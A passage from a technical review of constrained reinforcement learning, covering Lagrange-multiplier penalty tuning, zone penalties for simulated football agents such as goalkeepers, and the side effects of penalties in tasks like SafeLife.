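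The researchers trained Ant with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. With a penalty of 1, Ant maximised its reward but incurred very high costs outside the strip. With a penalty of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. If a useful penalty exists for this robot, it probably lies between 1 and 5, so a designer who tried only powers of ten could miss it.

Constrained policy optimisation calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update. It looks for the small policy change that most improves the return while keeping the estimated cost under the limit. If no small change would meet the limit, it makes an update that only reduces the cost. The method kept costs approximately within the limit in every environment tested, and in the simplest ones the cost settled almost exactly at the limit.

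Achiam and colleagues compared this with the gradual update rule. Under the rule, the final policy usually obeyed the limit, but the agent sometimes broke it during training. Ant's costs stayed near the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. They then rose sharply because the multiplier that had restrained a slow robot was too small for a fast one. Something similar could happen to a goalkeeper that suddenly learns to dribble. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks but could cut the return substantially.

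More recent work shows that the right weight still depends heavily on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for eight fixed penalty multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five environments. The largest multiplier that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in a dark-room navigation task, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. A weight that is acceptable in one environment can therefore be thirty times too large in another. A self-adjusting multiplier peaked, on average, at between a quarter and a half of these maximums, then declined slowly.

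### When no fixed weight works

A fixed penalty weight can fail even if the designer tries every possible value. Suppose a goalkeeper can go upfield many times in a match and gains the same amount each time. A fixed penalty then makes either every trip worthwhile or none, so no weight gives the goalkeeper a reason to go one time in ten.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the point with a monitoring task. An agent moves among three places, a base and two posts. From the base it must go to one of the posts, and from a post it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, which gives each place exactly a third of the time.

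Suppose fixed rewards replace the requirements, so that the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ at the first post and $\lambda_2$ at the second. If both post rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is every other step. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, it stays at the first post forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss to any other policy.

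Ramirez and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for an angle $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty of $c \sin x$ gives 90 degrees for every $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for every $c$ above 1, which is stricter than necessary. Ant's jump from ignoring the strip at a penalty of 1 to earning no reward at 5 looks similar, although Achiam and colleagues did not test the values in between.

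Adjustable multipliers solve the monitoring task by making the agent switch between posts. While the agent neglects the first post, $\lambda_1$ rises, and once it is the largest reward, the agent goes there and stays. As the agent exceeds the time required there, $\lambda_1$ falls and the agent leaves. Each multiplier thus tracks how far the agent is behind on the time required at its post. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the time the agent spends at each post meets the requirements in the long run, even though none of the policies it switches between would meet them alone.

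Stopping the updates can therefore leave the agent with a bad policy. A goalkeeper trained this way and then frozen might never leave its box, or always leave it, depending on when training stopped. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the multipliers to the policy as an extra input during training and keep updating them afterwards, so the agent can switch behaviour immediately. In their test of the ordinary method, which has to relearn its policy each time, the switch came about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had crossed the critical value. Roy and colleagues' characters get comparable information by observing how often they have broken each requirement so far in the episode.

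### Multipliers that swing or run away

The delay between a change in the multiplier and a change in behaviour also causes oscillation. When the agent exceeds its limit, the multiplier rises, and it keeps rising while the agent is still learning to stay in its zone. By the time the agent has learned, the penalty is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls until leaving the zone is worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of these methods, reports significant oscillations in a popular version and attributes them to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and step size.

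*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another cause. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that best enforces the limit is zero if the agent is under the limit and as large as possible if it is over. A tiny change in the measured cost can therefore flip the multiplier between these values. The proposed method adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier changes smoothly with the size of the violation.

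Several remedies come from control engineering, where thermostats and other controllers have long had the same problem. The ordinary rule bases the penalty on the accumulated total of past violations. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced overshoot by adding terms for the current violation and how fast it is changing. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that these controllers still oscillate and often let the agent break its limits. They propose another controller and report that it reduces violations by up to 74 per cent, though that is the best case for their own method. New remedies keep appearing, which suggests that nobody has solved the problem.

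If the agent can't meet a requirement, the multiplier keeps rising. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring a character never to touch the ground, then replacing that requirement with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. A goalkeeper that starts training far from its box and takes a long time to find it could have the same problem. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making the weights on the reward and all the requirements add up to 1. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the SafePO library's documentation, shows a simpler version that divides the combined score by $1 + \lambda$. The updates then stay about the same size however large the multiplier becomes.

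Some methods learn a separate multiplier for every state, which could let a goalkeeper's penalty depend on where the ball is. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the network producing these multipliers can spread high penalties into safe areas next to dangerous ones. A goalkeeper might then avoid the front of its own box.

All these experiments train a single agent. In a team, the time a goalkeeper spends outside its zone also changes as its teammates and opponents improve, so its multiplier has to keep adjusting to those changes.

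### What an average allows

An average limit permits rare, long exits. If matches last 3,000 steps, a goalkeeper could meet a 1 per cent limit exactly by spending 30 steps outside its box in every match, or by staying inside for 99 matches and spending the whole of the hundredth upfield. An indicator cost also counts every step outside equally, whether the ball is at the far end or an opponent is about to shoot. The goalkeeper therefore has an incentive to save its allowance for the moments when leaving earns the most reward, even if some of them are risky.

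*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes two stricter kinds of limit. A chance constraint restricts how often an episode may go over budget. A designer could allow more than 60 steps outside in at most one match in a thousand, which would rule out the goalkeeper that abandons every hundredth match. The other kind limits the average number of steps outside in the worst episodes. In the worst 1 per cent of matches, that goalkeeper spends 3,000 steps outside and the steady one only 30.

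To obey either limit, the agent needs to know how much of its allowance it has used. The method adds this amount to the state and subtracts reward once the agent breaks the limit. The designer can make the penalty as harsh as they like. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that gives a reward of minus infinity after the allowance runs out, so that in theory the best policy almost never exceeds it. An infinite penalty suits a robot near people better than a goalkeeper, who should still be able to leave its zone for a certain save after using up its allowance.

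### When the zone is hard to draw

A designer may recognize good goalkeeping but be unable to specify where the goalkeeper should and shouldn't go. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the forbidden region from demonstrations. It assumes that the designer can write down the task reward, and it looks for cases where the demonstrator could have earned more reward but didn't. For example, if an expert takes the longer of two routes to a goal, the shorter one probably crosses a forbidden region.

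*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that alternates between two steps. The first trains an agent to maximise the known reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the current estimate of what is forbidden. The second compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's and updates a neural network that estimates whether each combination of state and action is allowed. Combinations that the agent visits and the expert avoids become more likely to count as forbidden. An extra term favours forbidding as little as possible, since otherwise the network could classify everything the expert hadn't done as forbidden.

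In one test, two simulated robots earned reward for covering distance. Running backwards was easier, but the experts never went more than 3 units behind the starting point. Agents trained with the inferred constraint matched the experts, as did agents trained with an adapted version of a standard imitation method. The researchers then transferred the constraints learned from the four-legged robot to a simple point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method let the new robots perform at expert level. The other constraints kept the new robots out of the forbidden region but ruled out so much else that they earned less than robots that ignored the constraint.

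The method's derivation requires every action to have a predictable result, which isn't the case in football because opponents also affect what happens. The method also learns only absolute prohibitions, and it couldn't simply forbid the area outside the box because a good goalkeeper sometimes leaves it. It would have to learn which combinations of positions make leaving wrong, such as being upfield while an opponent has the ball near the goal, and it would need demonstrations that cover enough of these combinations.

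## Do penalised zones produce the intended roles, and do the roles hold?

A goalkeeper can meet a limit on time outside its box by staying inside for 99 per cent of a match, but that alone doesn't give it a role. To show that the penalty produced a role, a researcher has to compare the goalkeeper's behaviour with its teammates' and then retrain the same team without the penalty.

Several groups have trained football agents with rewards that depend on where a player stands. None of the systems described here penalises a player for leaving an assigned zone, so their evidence about role zones is indirect. The closest reward encourages each robot to move towards a home position.

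### Robots with a home position

Kim and colleagues trained teams of five simulated robots: a goalkeeper, two defenders and two forwards. Each robot earns a role reward. One part depends on how far the robot is from the default position for its role. The other parts depend on the robot's angle and speed relative to the ball, whether the ball has moved closer to the opponents' goal, and whether the robot has touched the ball in the last ten steps. The positional part works much like a penalty that grows with distance from a zone, except that the zone is a single point, so the robot has no area in which it can move without penalty.

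Each training step has two stages. In the first, each role's network learns from the role reward. In the second, all the networks learn together from the role rewards plus a team reward, which includes 100 for a goal. The two defenders share a network, as do the two forwards.

The robots divided the work as intended. According to Kim and colleagues, the goalkeeper moved to block shots and kicked the ball away when it was within reach. The defenders mostly acted when the ball was in their own half, and otherwise placed themselves to stop counter-attacks. The forwards were the most active and tried to stay near the ball. Kim and colleagues only describe the play, and give no figures for how far each robot strayed from its expected position or how often the goal stood empty.

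After 200,000 training episodes, the researchers' team won every match against a team trained with COMA, 90 per cent against one trained with VDN and 80 per cent against one trained with QMIX, three established methods for training cooperating agents on a shared reward. After 100,000 episodes, it was winning only 20 per cent of its matches against the QMIX team. It also earned higher role rewards than the other teams, but a robot can raise its role reward by touching the ball more often, so this doesn't show that the robots kept their positions better.

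Even if the roles are as clear as the description suggests, the home positions may not be the cause, because the goalkeeper, defenders and forwards also have separate networks and different bodies. A robot with a lower top speed gains less from chasing the ball, whatever its reward for position. Kim and colleagues conclude that individual role rewards improve the policies, but their comparison changes the whole training method. Their only ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure its effect) tested the neural network's design.

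The length of the training episodes suggests that the home position does matter for the goalkeeper. Training cuts each match into episodes of 40 frames, so if the goalkeeper leaves and the other team scores much later, the goal may fall in a different episode from the decision that caused it. The home position gives the goalkeeper an immediate reason to go back. Training another team the same way, but without the home-position term, would show how much that term contributes.

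### Penalties for leaving and for crowding

TiZero, the eleven-a-side system by Lin and colleagues, trains only the ten outfield players. A simple rule-based program controls the goalkeeper, which would need a separate policy because it has its own set of actions and a different purpose. The best-known football system with positional penalties therefore provides no evidence about goalkeepers, the role a designer is most likely to want a zone for.

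TiZero has two such penalties. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward when a player is outside the playing area, so it applies at the arena boundary. The other subtracts 0.001 when teammates gather too closely. This directly discourages players from chasing the ball in a pack, but it doesn't assign anyone a position. Players can avoid the penalty with any arrangement that leaves enough space between them, including one in which nobody defends.

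*Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues, 2026) reuses TiZero's rewards and gives exact values for the crowding penalty. The team loses 0.00002 for each pair of teammates closer than 0.05 distance units and gains 0.0001 per step for possession. Three players close together around the ball make three pairs, for a penalty of 0.00006, so the team still gains overall. Four players make six pairs, and the penalty of 0.00012 exceeds the possession reward. If all ten outfield players cluster, they make 45 pairs and the penalty is 0.0009.

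The penalty thus discourages large groups but not small ones, though the prospect of a goal can outweigh it. A goal gives a reward of 1. If all ten players push the ball upfield together for 100 steps, the crowding penalty is 0.09, so without discounting the push is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a goal by more than nine percentage points compared with spreading out.

Both penalties fall on the whole team, because every TiZero player receives the same reward. When one winger runs off the pitch, all ten players lose 0.001, and training over many matches must link the loss to that winger's movement. The players can still learn different behaviour, since the shared network receives each player's number as an input, but the reward doesn't link any number to a particular part of the pitch. The two teams' rewards add up to zero, so a team gains a little whenever its opponents bunch up.

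TiZero's players cooperated, averaging 19.2 passes and 1.30 assists per match, compared with 7.0 and 0.61 for TiKick, the strongest earlier system. They won 85 per cent of their evaluation matches. A team can't pass that often if everyone is standing around the ball. However, the reward also includes 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal, so the passing could have appeared without the crowding penalty. The main paper's ablations don't show what either penalty contributed to the football, because Lin and colleagues compared learning algorithms in a cooking game and a simple world of moving particles, and ways of choosing opponents in noughts and crosses and Connect Four.

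Baghi and colleagues don't settle the question either. They wanted to cut TiZero's training from weeks to days, and they compared a standard version with one that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Both versions keep both penalties. After about a week of training, the teams attempted around 30 passes per match against a scripted opponent of medium strength, but the standard version took only 0.66 shots per match and the version with the bonus took 0.11. A team can therefore train under these penalties for a week and still hardly threaten the goal. TiZero scored 3.42 goals per match after 45 days, but the two projects used different networks and evaluation opponents, so the difference can't be attributed to training time alone. The standard version averaged 31 passes with a standard deviation of about 22, so the amount of passing varied widely under the same rewards.

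In the early stages of this training, a game ends as soon as a player goes out of bounds. As with other penalties combined with an early ending, this gives a team that is about to concede a reason to go out of bounds, since the penalty for that is 0.001 and the penalty for conceding is 1. The teams can't have done this in most games, because every team passed all ten early stages, and a team had to win between 55 and 75 per cent of its games to pass each stage.

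### A goalkeeper drawn to a line

*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* is the most detailed published study of whether a trained agent behaves like a goalkeeper. Electronic Arts trained the agent for a commercial product. The agent controls only the goalkeeper's positioning. It chooses a target position and how fast to move there, based on the ball, the goal, the five opponents closest to the goal and the four closest teammates. Hand-written programs control all the other players.

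The goalkeeper earns one reward for catching or deflecting the ball and another, at every step, for playing near the middle line, which runs from the ball to the centre of the goal. It is penalised for jerky movement. According to the paper's appendix, the second reward is meant to make the goalkeeper cover most of the area of the goal. The appendix gives no formula or weights, so readers can't calculate how much saving ability the goalkeeper would give up for a better position.

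This is a bonus for being near a moving line, which works differently from a penalty for leaving a fixed box. A goalkeeper in the wrong corner of its box avoids the penalty but is far from the line, while a goalkeeper well outside the box, directly between the ball and the goal, is exactly on the line. The bonus therefore trains the goalkeeper to favour the correct side, and the goalkeeper learns from its saves how far to come out.

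That freedom matters because a goalkeeper who comes out towards the ball has less width to guard. Suppose the ball is 20 metres straight in front of a goal 7.3 metres wide. On the goal line, the goalkeeper has to guard the full 7.3 metres. Five metres closer to the ball, ground shots on target pass through a gap about 5.5 metres wide. Ten metres out, the gap is under 4 metres, but an opponent has more room to lob the ball over the goalkeeper.

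The researchers designed this reward with help from a professional goalkeeper, who described real training situations and how a goalkeeper should act in them. Their early agents easily beat the game's built-in goalkeeper, but their noisy movement would have made them less believable and less fun to play against. An agent never tires, so it can make more saves by moving constantly. The line bonus and movement penalties mainly serve to stop this, and the team decided that smooth behaviour mattered more than pure performance.

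The training setup established much of the goalkeeper's role before the reward had any effect. The agent trained on short scenarios instead of whole matches, beginning with a ball rolling slowly away from the goal and a single attacker, and later including corner kicks and seven-a-side play. At the start of each of the three training phases, half of its training data came from the built-in goalkeeper. The researchers removed that data partway through each phase so the agent could surpass that goalkeeper. But an agent that starts in front of goal and learns partly from an existing goalkeeper can learn the role much more easily than a member of an untrained team can.

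In a test of 2,000 shots that neither goalkeeper had been designed around, the new goalkeeper saved 73.5 per cent and the built-in one 65.6 per cent. An experienced human player also played 400 games, facing one of the two at random without knowing which. The new goalkeeper saved 54.1 per cent of shots in these games and the built-in one 48.3 per cent. The new goalkeeper conceded a goal in 25.3 per cent of its games, against 29.1 per cent for the built-in one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

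The study also comes closest in this literature to testing a role directly. Experts wrote 344 tests, each of which places the players and the ball in a particular situation and checks what the goalkeeper does. In separate tests, for example, the goalkeeper has to move towards the right post when an attacker threatens it, reach a loose ball before the attacker, and head back to its goal after starting far away. The new goalkeeper passed 91.5 per cent of the tests and the built-in one passed 94 per cent. The researchers expected the built-in goalkeeper to do better because they had written the original tests for it. They report only the overall rate, which could hide a weakness in one kind of situation, such as getting back to goal.

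Further training shows how well the learned behaviour lasts. The researchers retrained the goalkeeper on three scenarios in which it had done badly, one at a time. In each round they trained new networks and took half the data from earlier experience so that the goalkeeper would keep its existing skills. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

| Evaluated on | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
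|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of main training | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Scenario 1 | 28.4 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Scenario 2 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| Scenario 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |

The paper calls the losses on earlier scenarios slight, which is true of the main training scenarios, where the rate fell by no more than two points. On scenario 2, however, training on scenario 1 wiped out the goalkeeper's modest initial success, and later training on scenario 3 lowered the rate by 11 points. The average over all four rows still rose from 33 to 55 per cent, so the retraining was worthwhile. But a designer who keeps training a team after its roles have formed should still expect some of the behaviour to fade, even with old experience mixed in.

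*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* shows that an agent with a positional reward can become a convincing goalkeeper, and the company has since used the method in a released game. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the line bonus. Its ablations remove parts of the learning method, such as the built-in goalkeeper's data and the periodic resetting of the networks, but never change the reward. An agent trained only on saves and smooth movement might have learned to stand on the middle line anyway, because standing there helps it save shots.

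### Roles without zones

A designer can also create a goalkeeper by changing what a player earns for goals, without mentioning position at all. The goalie in the 2019 work on hierarchical critics, for example, had a reward function of its own. Suppose a goalkeeper gets 0.1 when its team scores and loses 1 when it concedes, while a striker gets 1 and loses 0.1. Let $\Delta s$ be the change in the chance of scoring if the player goes upfield, and $\Delta k$ the change in the chance of conceding. With a reward of $a$ for scoring and a loss of $b$ for conceding, going is worthwhile when

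$$a\,\Delta s > b\,\Delta k$$

If a run raises the chance of scoring by 15 percentage points and the chance of conceding by 5, a player who values both equally gains 0.10 and should make the run. A striker that weights conceding a tenth as much as scoring gains 0.145. A goalkeeper with the opposite weights gains 0.015 from the extra chance of scoring but loses 0.05 from the extra chance of conceding, so it should stay. The goalkeeper should still leave its box for a loose ball if that makes conceding less likely, but a flat zone penalty penalises every step it takes outside, however useful.

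Weighting the goals this way has two drawbacks. Goals are rare, so a goalkeeper may leave its goal empty many times before an opponent scores as a result, whereas a zone penalty applies at the first step outside the zone. The goalkeeper also learns to prevent goals by any means, which might include running upfield to tackle the opposing striker, so it won't necessarily stay where a goalkeeper normally stands.

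A goalkeeper emerged in Bettini and colleagues' teams, whose agents had a general requirement to be different. This complicates the evidence for every other method, because finding a goalkeeper in a team with a zone penalty doesn't show that the penalty produced it.

### Searching for situations that break a team

A role that appears in ordinary matches may fail in unusual ones. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a trained team makes strategic mistakes, and applies it to TiZero. MADRID looks for situations with high regret, the gap between the performance of the best possible policy and that of the tested policy. Nobody knows the best policy for a full game of football, so MADRID estimates regret by comparing the tested policy with a set of reference policies.

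The search in Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024) divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and keeps an archive of situations for each cell and each reference policy. At every iteration, it picks a stored situation, alters it slightly, and measures the regret of the new version. If the regret is higher than before, it adds the new version to the archive. This collects bad situations from across the whole pitch, whereas an ordinary search might return many versions of the same one.

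TiZero had ranked first on a public leaderboard in October 2022, with a win rate of 95.8 per cent, but the search still found many mistakes. According to Samvelyan, the team was weak near the opponents' goal, misjudged offside and scored own goals.

Offside is the most relevant of these to zones. The forbidden region depends on where the defenders are, so its shape changes from moment to moment. Neither of TiZero's positional penalties covers offside, so the players had to learn it from its effect on play, and the search found situations where they hadn't. A rule such as "stay in the box unless you can reach the ball first" also depends on other players' positions, and a goalkeeper could similarly fail to learn it for some situations.

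The search doesn't show whether TiZero's players lose their roles, because regret measures how well a team does, and a team could do well or badly whether or not its players keep their roles. Replacing regret with a different measure would let the same method test a role directly. For example, a designer could search for situations in which a goalkeeper spends the most time outside its box while an opponent has a clear path to goal. The archive would then show where on the pitch the ball has to be for the role to fail.

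### Tests that would isolate the penalty

Four tests would separate the effect of a zone penalty from everything else that shapes a role: training without the penalty, removing it after training, changing the opponent, and moving the zone. None of the football experiments described above moves a positional term or removes one before or after training. Several change the opponent but do not measure whether each player keeps its role.

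The simplest test is to train several teams with the penalty and several with it set to zero, keeping the networks, bodies, opponents and other rewards the same. A useful measure is the share of time the intended goalkeeper spends in its box minus the average share for its teammates, because staying there wouldn't count as a role if all five players did it. If the goalkeeper is there 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, the difference is 90 percentage points.

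Several runs are necessary because a goalkeeper may emerge even without the penalty. If five players are interchangeable and exactly one always ends up in goal, the intended player will be the goalkeeper by chance in one run out of five. The probability of this happening by chance in three runs out of three is 1 in 125, so that result with the penalty would be hard to attribute to luck. The KAIST robots aren't interchangeable, so a full test would vary their home positions, bodies and separate networks independently, giving eight combinations.

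Devlin and colleagues came closest to this test in their KeepAway experiments, where they trained teams with and without role-based shaping. But their agents could later regain any reward the shaping took away, which is not true of a zone penalty.

Continuing training without the penalty shows whether the role earns enough reward to last on its own. Training has to continue because a frozen policy would act exactly as before. If the goalkeeper soon starts chasing the ball again, only the penalty was keeping it in its zone. If it stays, its teammates may have learned to rely on it, so the team would now concede more goals if it left.

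A goalkeeper may stay in its box after the penalty is removed only because long training with the penalty has made it leave so rarely that it never discovers the change. To rule this out, the designer can start some episodes with the goalkeeper already upfield, where it will experience what it can earn there. If it still keeps to its box after this training, there is much stronger evidence that the game itself rewards the role.

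Changing the opponent tests whether a role depends on particular opponents' habits. Kim and colleagues played their robots against three evaluation teams, Baghi and colleagues used a scripted opponent that their teams had met only in the first stage of training, and the Electronic Arts goalkeeper faced a human. These matches measured goals, passes and saves. Recording each player's position as well would show whether the players kept their division of labour. It would also help to include opponents with a specific plan, such as shooting from a distance or drawing the goalkeeper out and passing around it. If a goalkeeper stays in its box against all of them but concedes far more goals against one, it has kept its position without continuing to do its job.

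Moving the zone is the strictest test, because a role produced by the penalty should move with it. A researcher could swap the expected positions of the KAIST defenders and forwards, then retrain the robots without changing their bodies. If the robots built as forwards now defend, the position term is strong enough to decide the role. If they keep attacking, their bodies or the rewards for playing the ball matter more.

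A trained goalkeeper can't follow a zone that the designer moves unless it can observe where the zone is. To run this test without retraining, the designer would have to include the zone's location in the observations and vary it between training episodes. The designer could then put the zone somewhere it had never been during training. If the goalkeeper goes there and stays, it has learned to respond to the zone, but if it returns to one of the old locations, it has only learned the positions used in training.

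## What else does the penalty change?

A penalty for leaving its box can make a goalkeeper worse at football, even if the goalkeeper stays in the box and plays the intended role. The goalkeeper may stay further inside than it needs to, pass up chances to help its team, or never discover a good way of playing that starts outside the box. Researchers have measured some of these effects, though mostly with penalties for something other than position.

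### Keeping too far inside

During training, agents choose some of their actions at random. A goalkeeper standing at the edge of its box will therefore sometimes step out by accident and lose reward. Suppose one action in ten is random, and one random action in four takes it over the line. It then steps out about once in 40 steps. If it returns at once and the penalty is 0.1 per step outside, it loses an average of 0.0025 reward per step by standing at the edge. The goalkeeper does better to move back unless standing at the edge earns it at least that much more per step than standing further in.

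Whether it learns to do so depends on the algorithm. Sarsa, a common learning algorithm, estimates an action's value as if the agent will keep making random moves. Q-learning, another common algorithm, estimates it as if the agent will choose perfectly from then on. In a standard exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 for each step and 100 for falling off. An agent using Q-learning learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and occasionally falls, while one using Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* describes a robot that learns through Sarsa to avoid the top of a flight of stairs, even if the best policy would take it there.

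This caution makes sense while the goalkeeper sometimes moves at random. If the designer then switches off the random moves, the goalkeeper still stays back from the line, even though it would no longer cross it by accident.

A heavy enough penalty may make an agent stop moving. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a low penalty on the torque and speed of a robot's joints led to unnatural movement, and a high one left the robot standing still. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in a robot meant to walk at a commanded speed. These penalties apply to movement itself, so they encourage standing still more directly than a zone penalty does.

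*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) examines whether a constant negative reward harms navigation, using a version of Baker and colleagues' game with flying drones. Each episode lasts up to 3,072 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent of it. A seeker earns 0.001 for each frame in which it can see a hider and 1 for hitting one, which ends the episode. The researchers chose not to penalise a seeker when no hider is in view, because it would lose reward even while on the right path to one.

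They argue that agents learn faster with fewer or smaller penalties, but they offer little evidence for this claim about reward design. They report no comparison between seekers trained with and without the constant penalty. Their main controlled comparison, over 3.3 million steps, tested whether hiders benefit from levels of increasing difficulty. Three preliminary experiments used different collision penalties, but also different targets and boundaries.

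The argument can only be about how quickly agents learn. In an episode of fixed length, a designer could replace the reward of 0.001 for seeing a hider with a penalty of 0.001 for not seeing one. Every policy's total reward would fall by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the same. In the drone game, where a hit ends the episode, the penalty would even give seekers a reason to hurry.

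The hiders are a clearer example of over-caution. They tended to stay motionless in corners of the boundary to avoid a large penalty for colliding with seekers. The researchers call this a glitch and don't report how often it happened.

If the penalty grows with distance outside the zone, an agent loses less reward for accidentally stepping over the edge. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses this kind of penalty for the joints of simulated robots, with no penalty inside the permitted range and a penalty proportional to the distance beyond it. If a goalkeeper lost 0.01 per step for each metre outside its box, it would lose 0.001 per step at 10 centimetres out and 0.1 at 10 metres out. The goalkeeper could then use the whole box, but it would also go slightly over the line for small gains, so a designer who needs a strict limit should start the penalty a little inside that limit.

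The designer can also introduce the penalty gradually, by multiplying it by a factor that rises during training:

$$r'_t = r_t - k\,c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{outside}], \qquad k \text{ rising from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

Both walking-robot projects did this with their own penalties, so that the robot learned to move before it had to move efficiently. *GeCCo* (2025) starts its penalties for wrong foot contacts at zero and raises them as the robot reaches harder levels.

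*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) compares agents trained with all the reward terms from the start with agents trained on the task reward first and the rest later, at eight penalty weights from 0 to 1. Both groups ended up with similar penalties, but the agents trained in two phases were better at the task, and their advantage grew as the penalty weight increased.

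A designer who doesn't know how fast to tighten the rule could follow *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025). Its first training stage puts no limits on the state, the second sets a limit based on how far the agent strayed in the first, and later stages tighten that limit to zero. For a goalkeeper, the permitted area would shrink step by step until it matches the box. *Learning to Recover* (2025) instead loosens its requirements at the start of every episode so that a fallen robot can try different ways of getting up, but its researchers observed that this can slow learning.

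### Doing worse at the main task

A gradual start doesn't help when the task requires what the penalty discourages. The best evidence comes from SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles built to study side effects (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). Living cells on the grid spread and die by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for creating cells in marked places or removing red ones, then heads for an exit. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, and damaging them doesn't affect the task reward.

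The agent loses a fixed amount, $\lambda$, for each cell that changes from its starting state, and gets it back if the cell returns to that state. Unlike a zone penalty, this penalty doesn't depend on where the agent stands, and it applies once per change instead of at every step. It also applies to changes the agent didn't cause. The table gives the results on levels without random elements, as percentages of the maximum.

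| $\lambda$ | Creation: task done | Creation: green damage | Removal: task done | Removal: green damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 35 | 76 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 33 | 70 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 42 | 21 | 70 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 13 | 49 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 27 | 13 | 53 | 10 |

A moderate penalty worked fairly well for the creation agents. At 1.0, they did 40 per cent less damage and lost only six points of performance. At 1.5, they lost another 16 points, and most episodes ran close to the limit of 1,000 steps. Wainwright and Eckersley had raised the penalties slowly during training, but that did not prevent the further loss or the long episodes.

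Results were worse on harder levels. In a navigation task, where the agent only had to reach the exit, 64 per cent of attempts succeeded without a penalty, compared with 6.7 per cent with a penalty of 0.1 and 3.4 per cent with 0.2. The penalty did not reduce the damage either. The agent had no memory and often got caught in loops even without a penalty, so a better agent might have coped with the penalty.

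Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a finer sweep of penalty weights. On creation levels with random elements, agents could get fairly high reward or low side effects, but not both. The sweep's combined score gives up to 75 points for the task and subtracts 200 times the side effects, so a side-effect score of 0.375 cancels a perfect performance. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and every agent in the sweep scored lower. In the removal task, the penalty weight hardly mattered until about 0.35. Above that, performance collapsed before side effects fell, so no weight in between gave a good compromise.

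These figures probably overstate how much a zone penalty would reduce task performance. SafeLife's penalty applies to nearly every cell, and the agent has to change cells to do its job. In levels where new cells appear at random, the penalty also gave agents a reason to destroy those cells. A zone penalty depends only on the agent's own position, and many of a goalkeeper's useful actions take place inside its box. The loss should therefore depend on how much of the task reward is earned outside the zone. A goalkeeper rewarded mainly for saves should lose little, but more if it is also rewarded for moving the ball forward.

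A penalty can even improve performance. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a different penalty on SafeLife. The agent loses reward when an action changes its ability to pursue a second, automatically generated goal. Easily reversible actions incur little penalty. On creation levels with random elements, the agent earned 111 per cent of an unpenalised agent's reward, with 39 per cent of the side effects. On crowded levels without random elements, it had 63 per cent of the unpenalised agent's side effects but earned less reward. When the penalty was weighted much more heavily, the agent stopped moving entirely.

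No penalty can raise the maximum task reward a single agent could earn. But trained agents rarely reach that maximum, and Turner and colleagues suggest that their penalty may have worked as shaping, guiding the agent towards good behaviour sooner. A zone penalty could do the same for a goalkeeper if the box is where it should learn to play, but if the designer has drawn the box badly, the penalty would guide the goalkeeper to the wrong place.

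### Solutions the agent never finds

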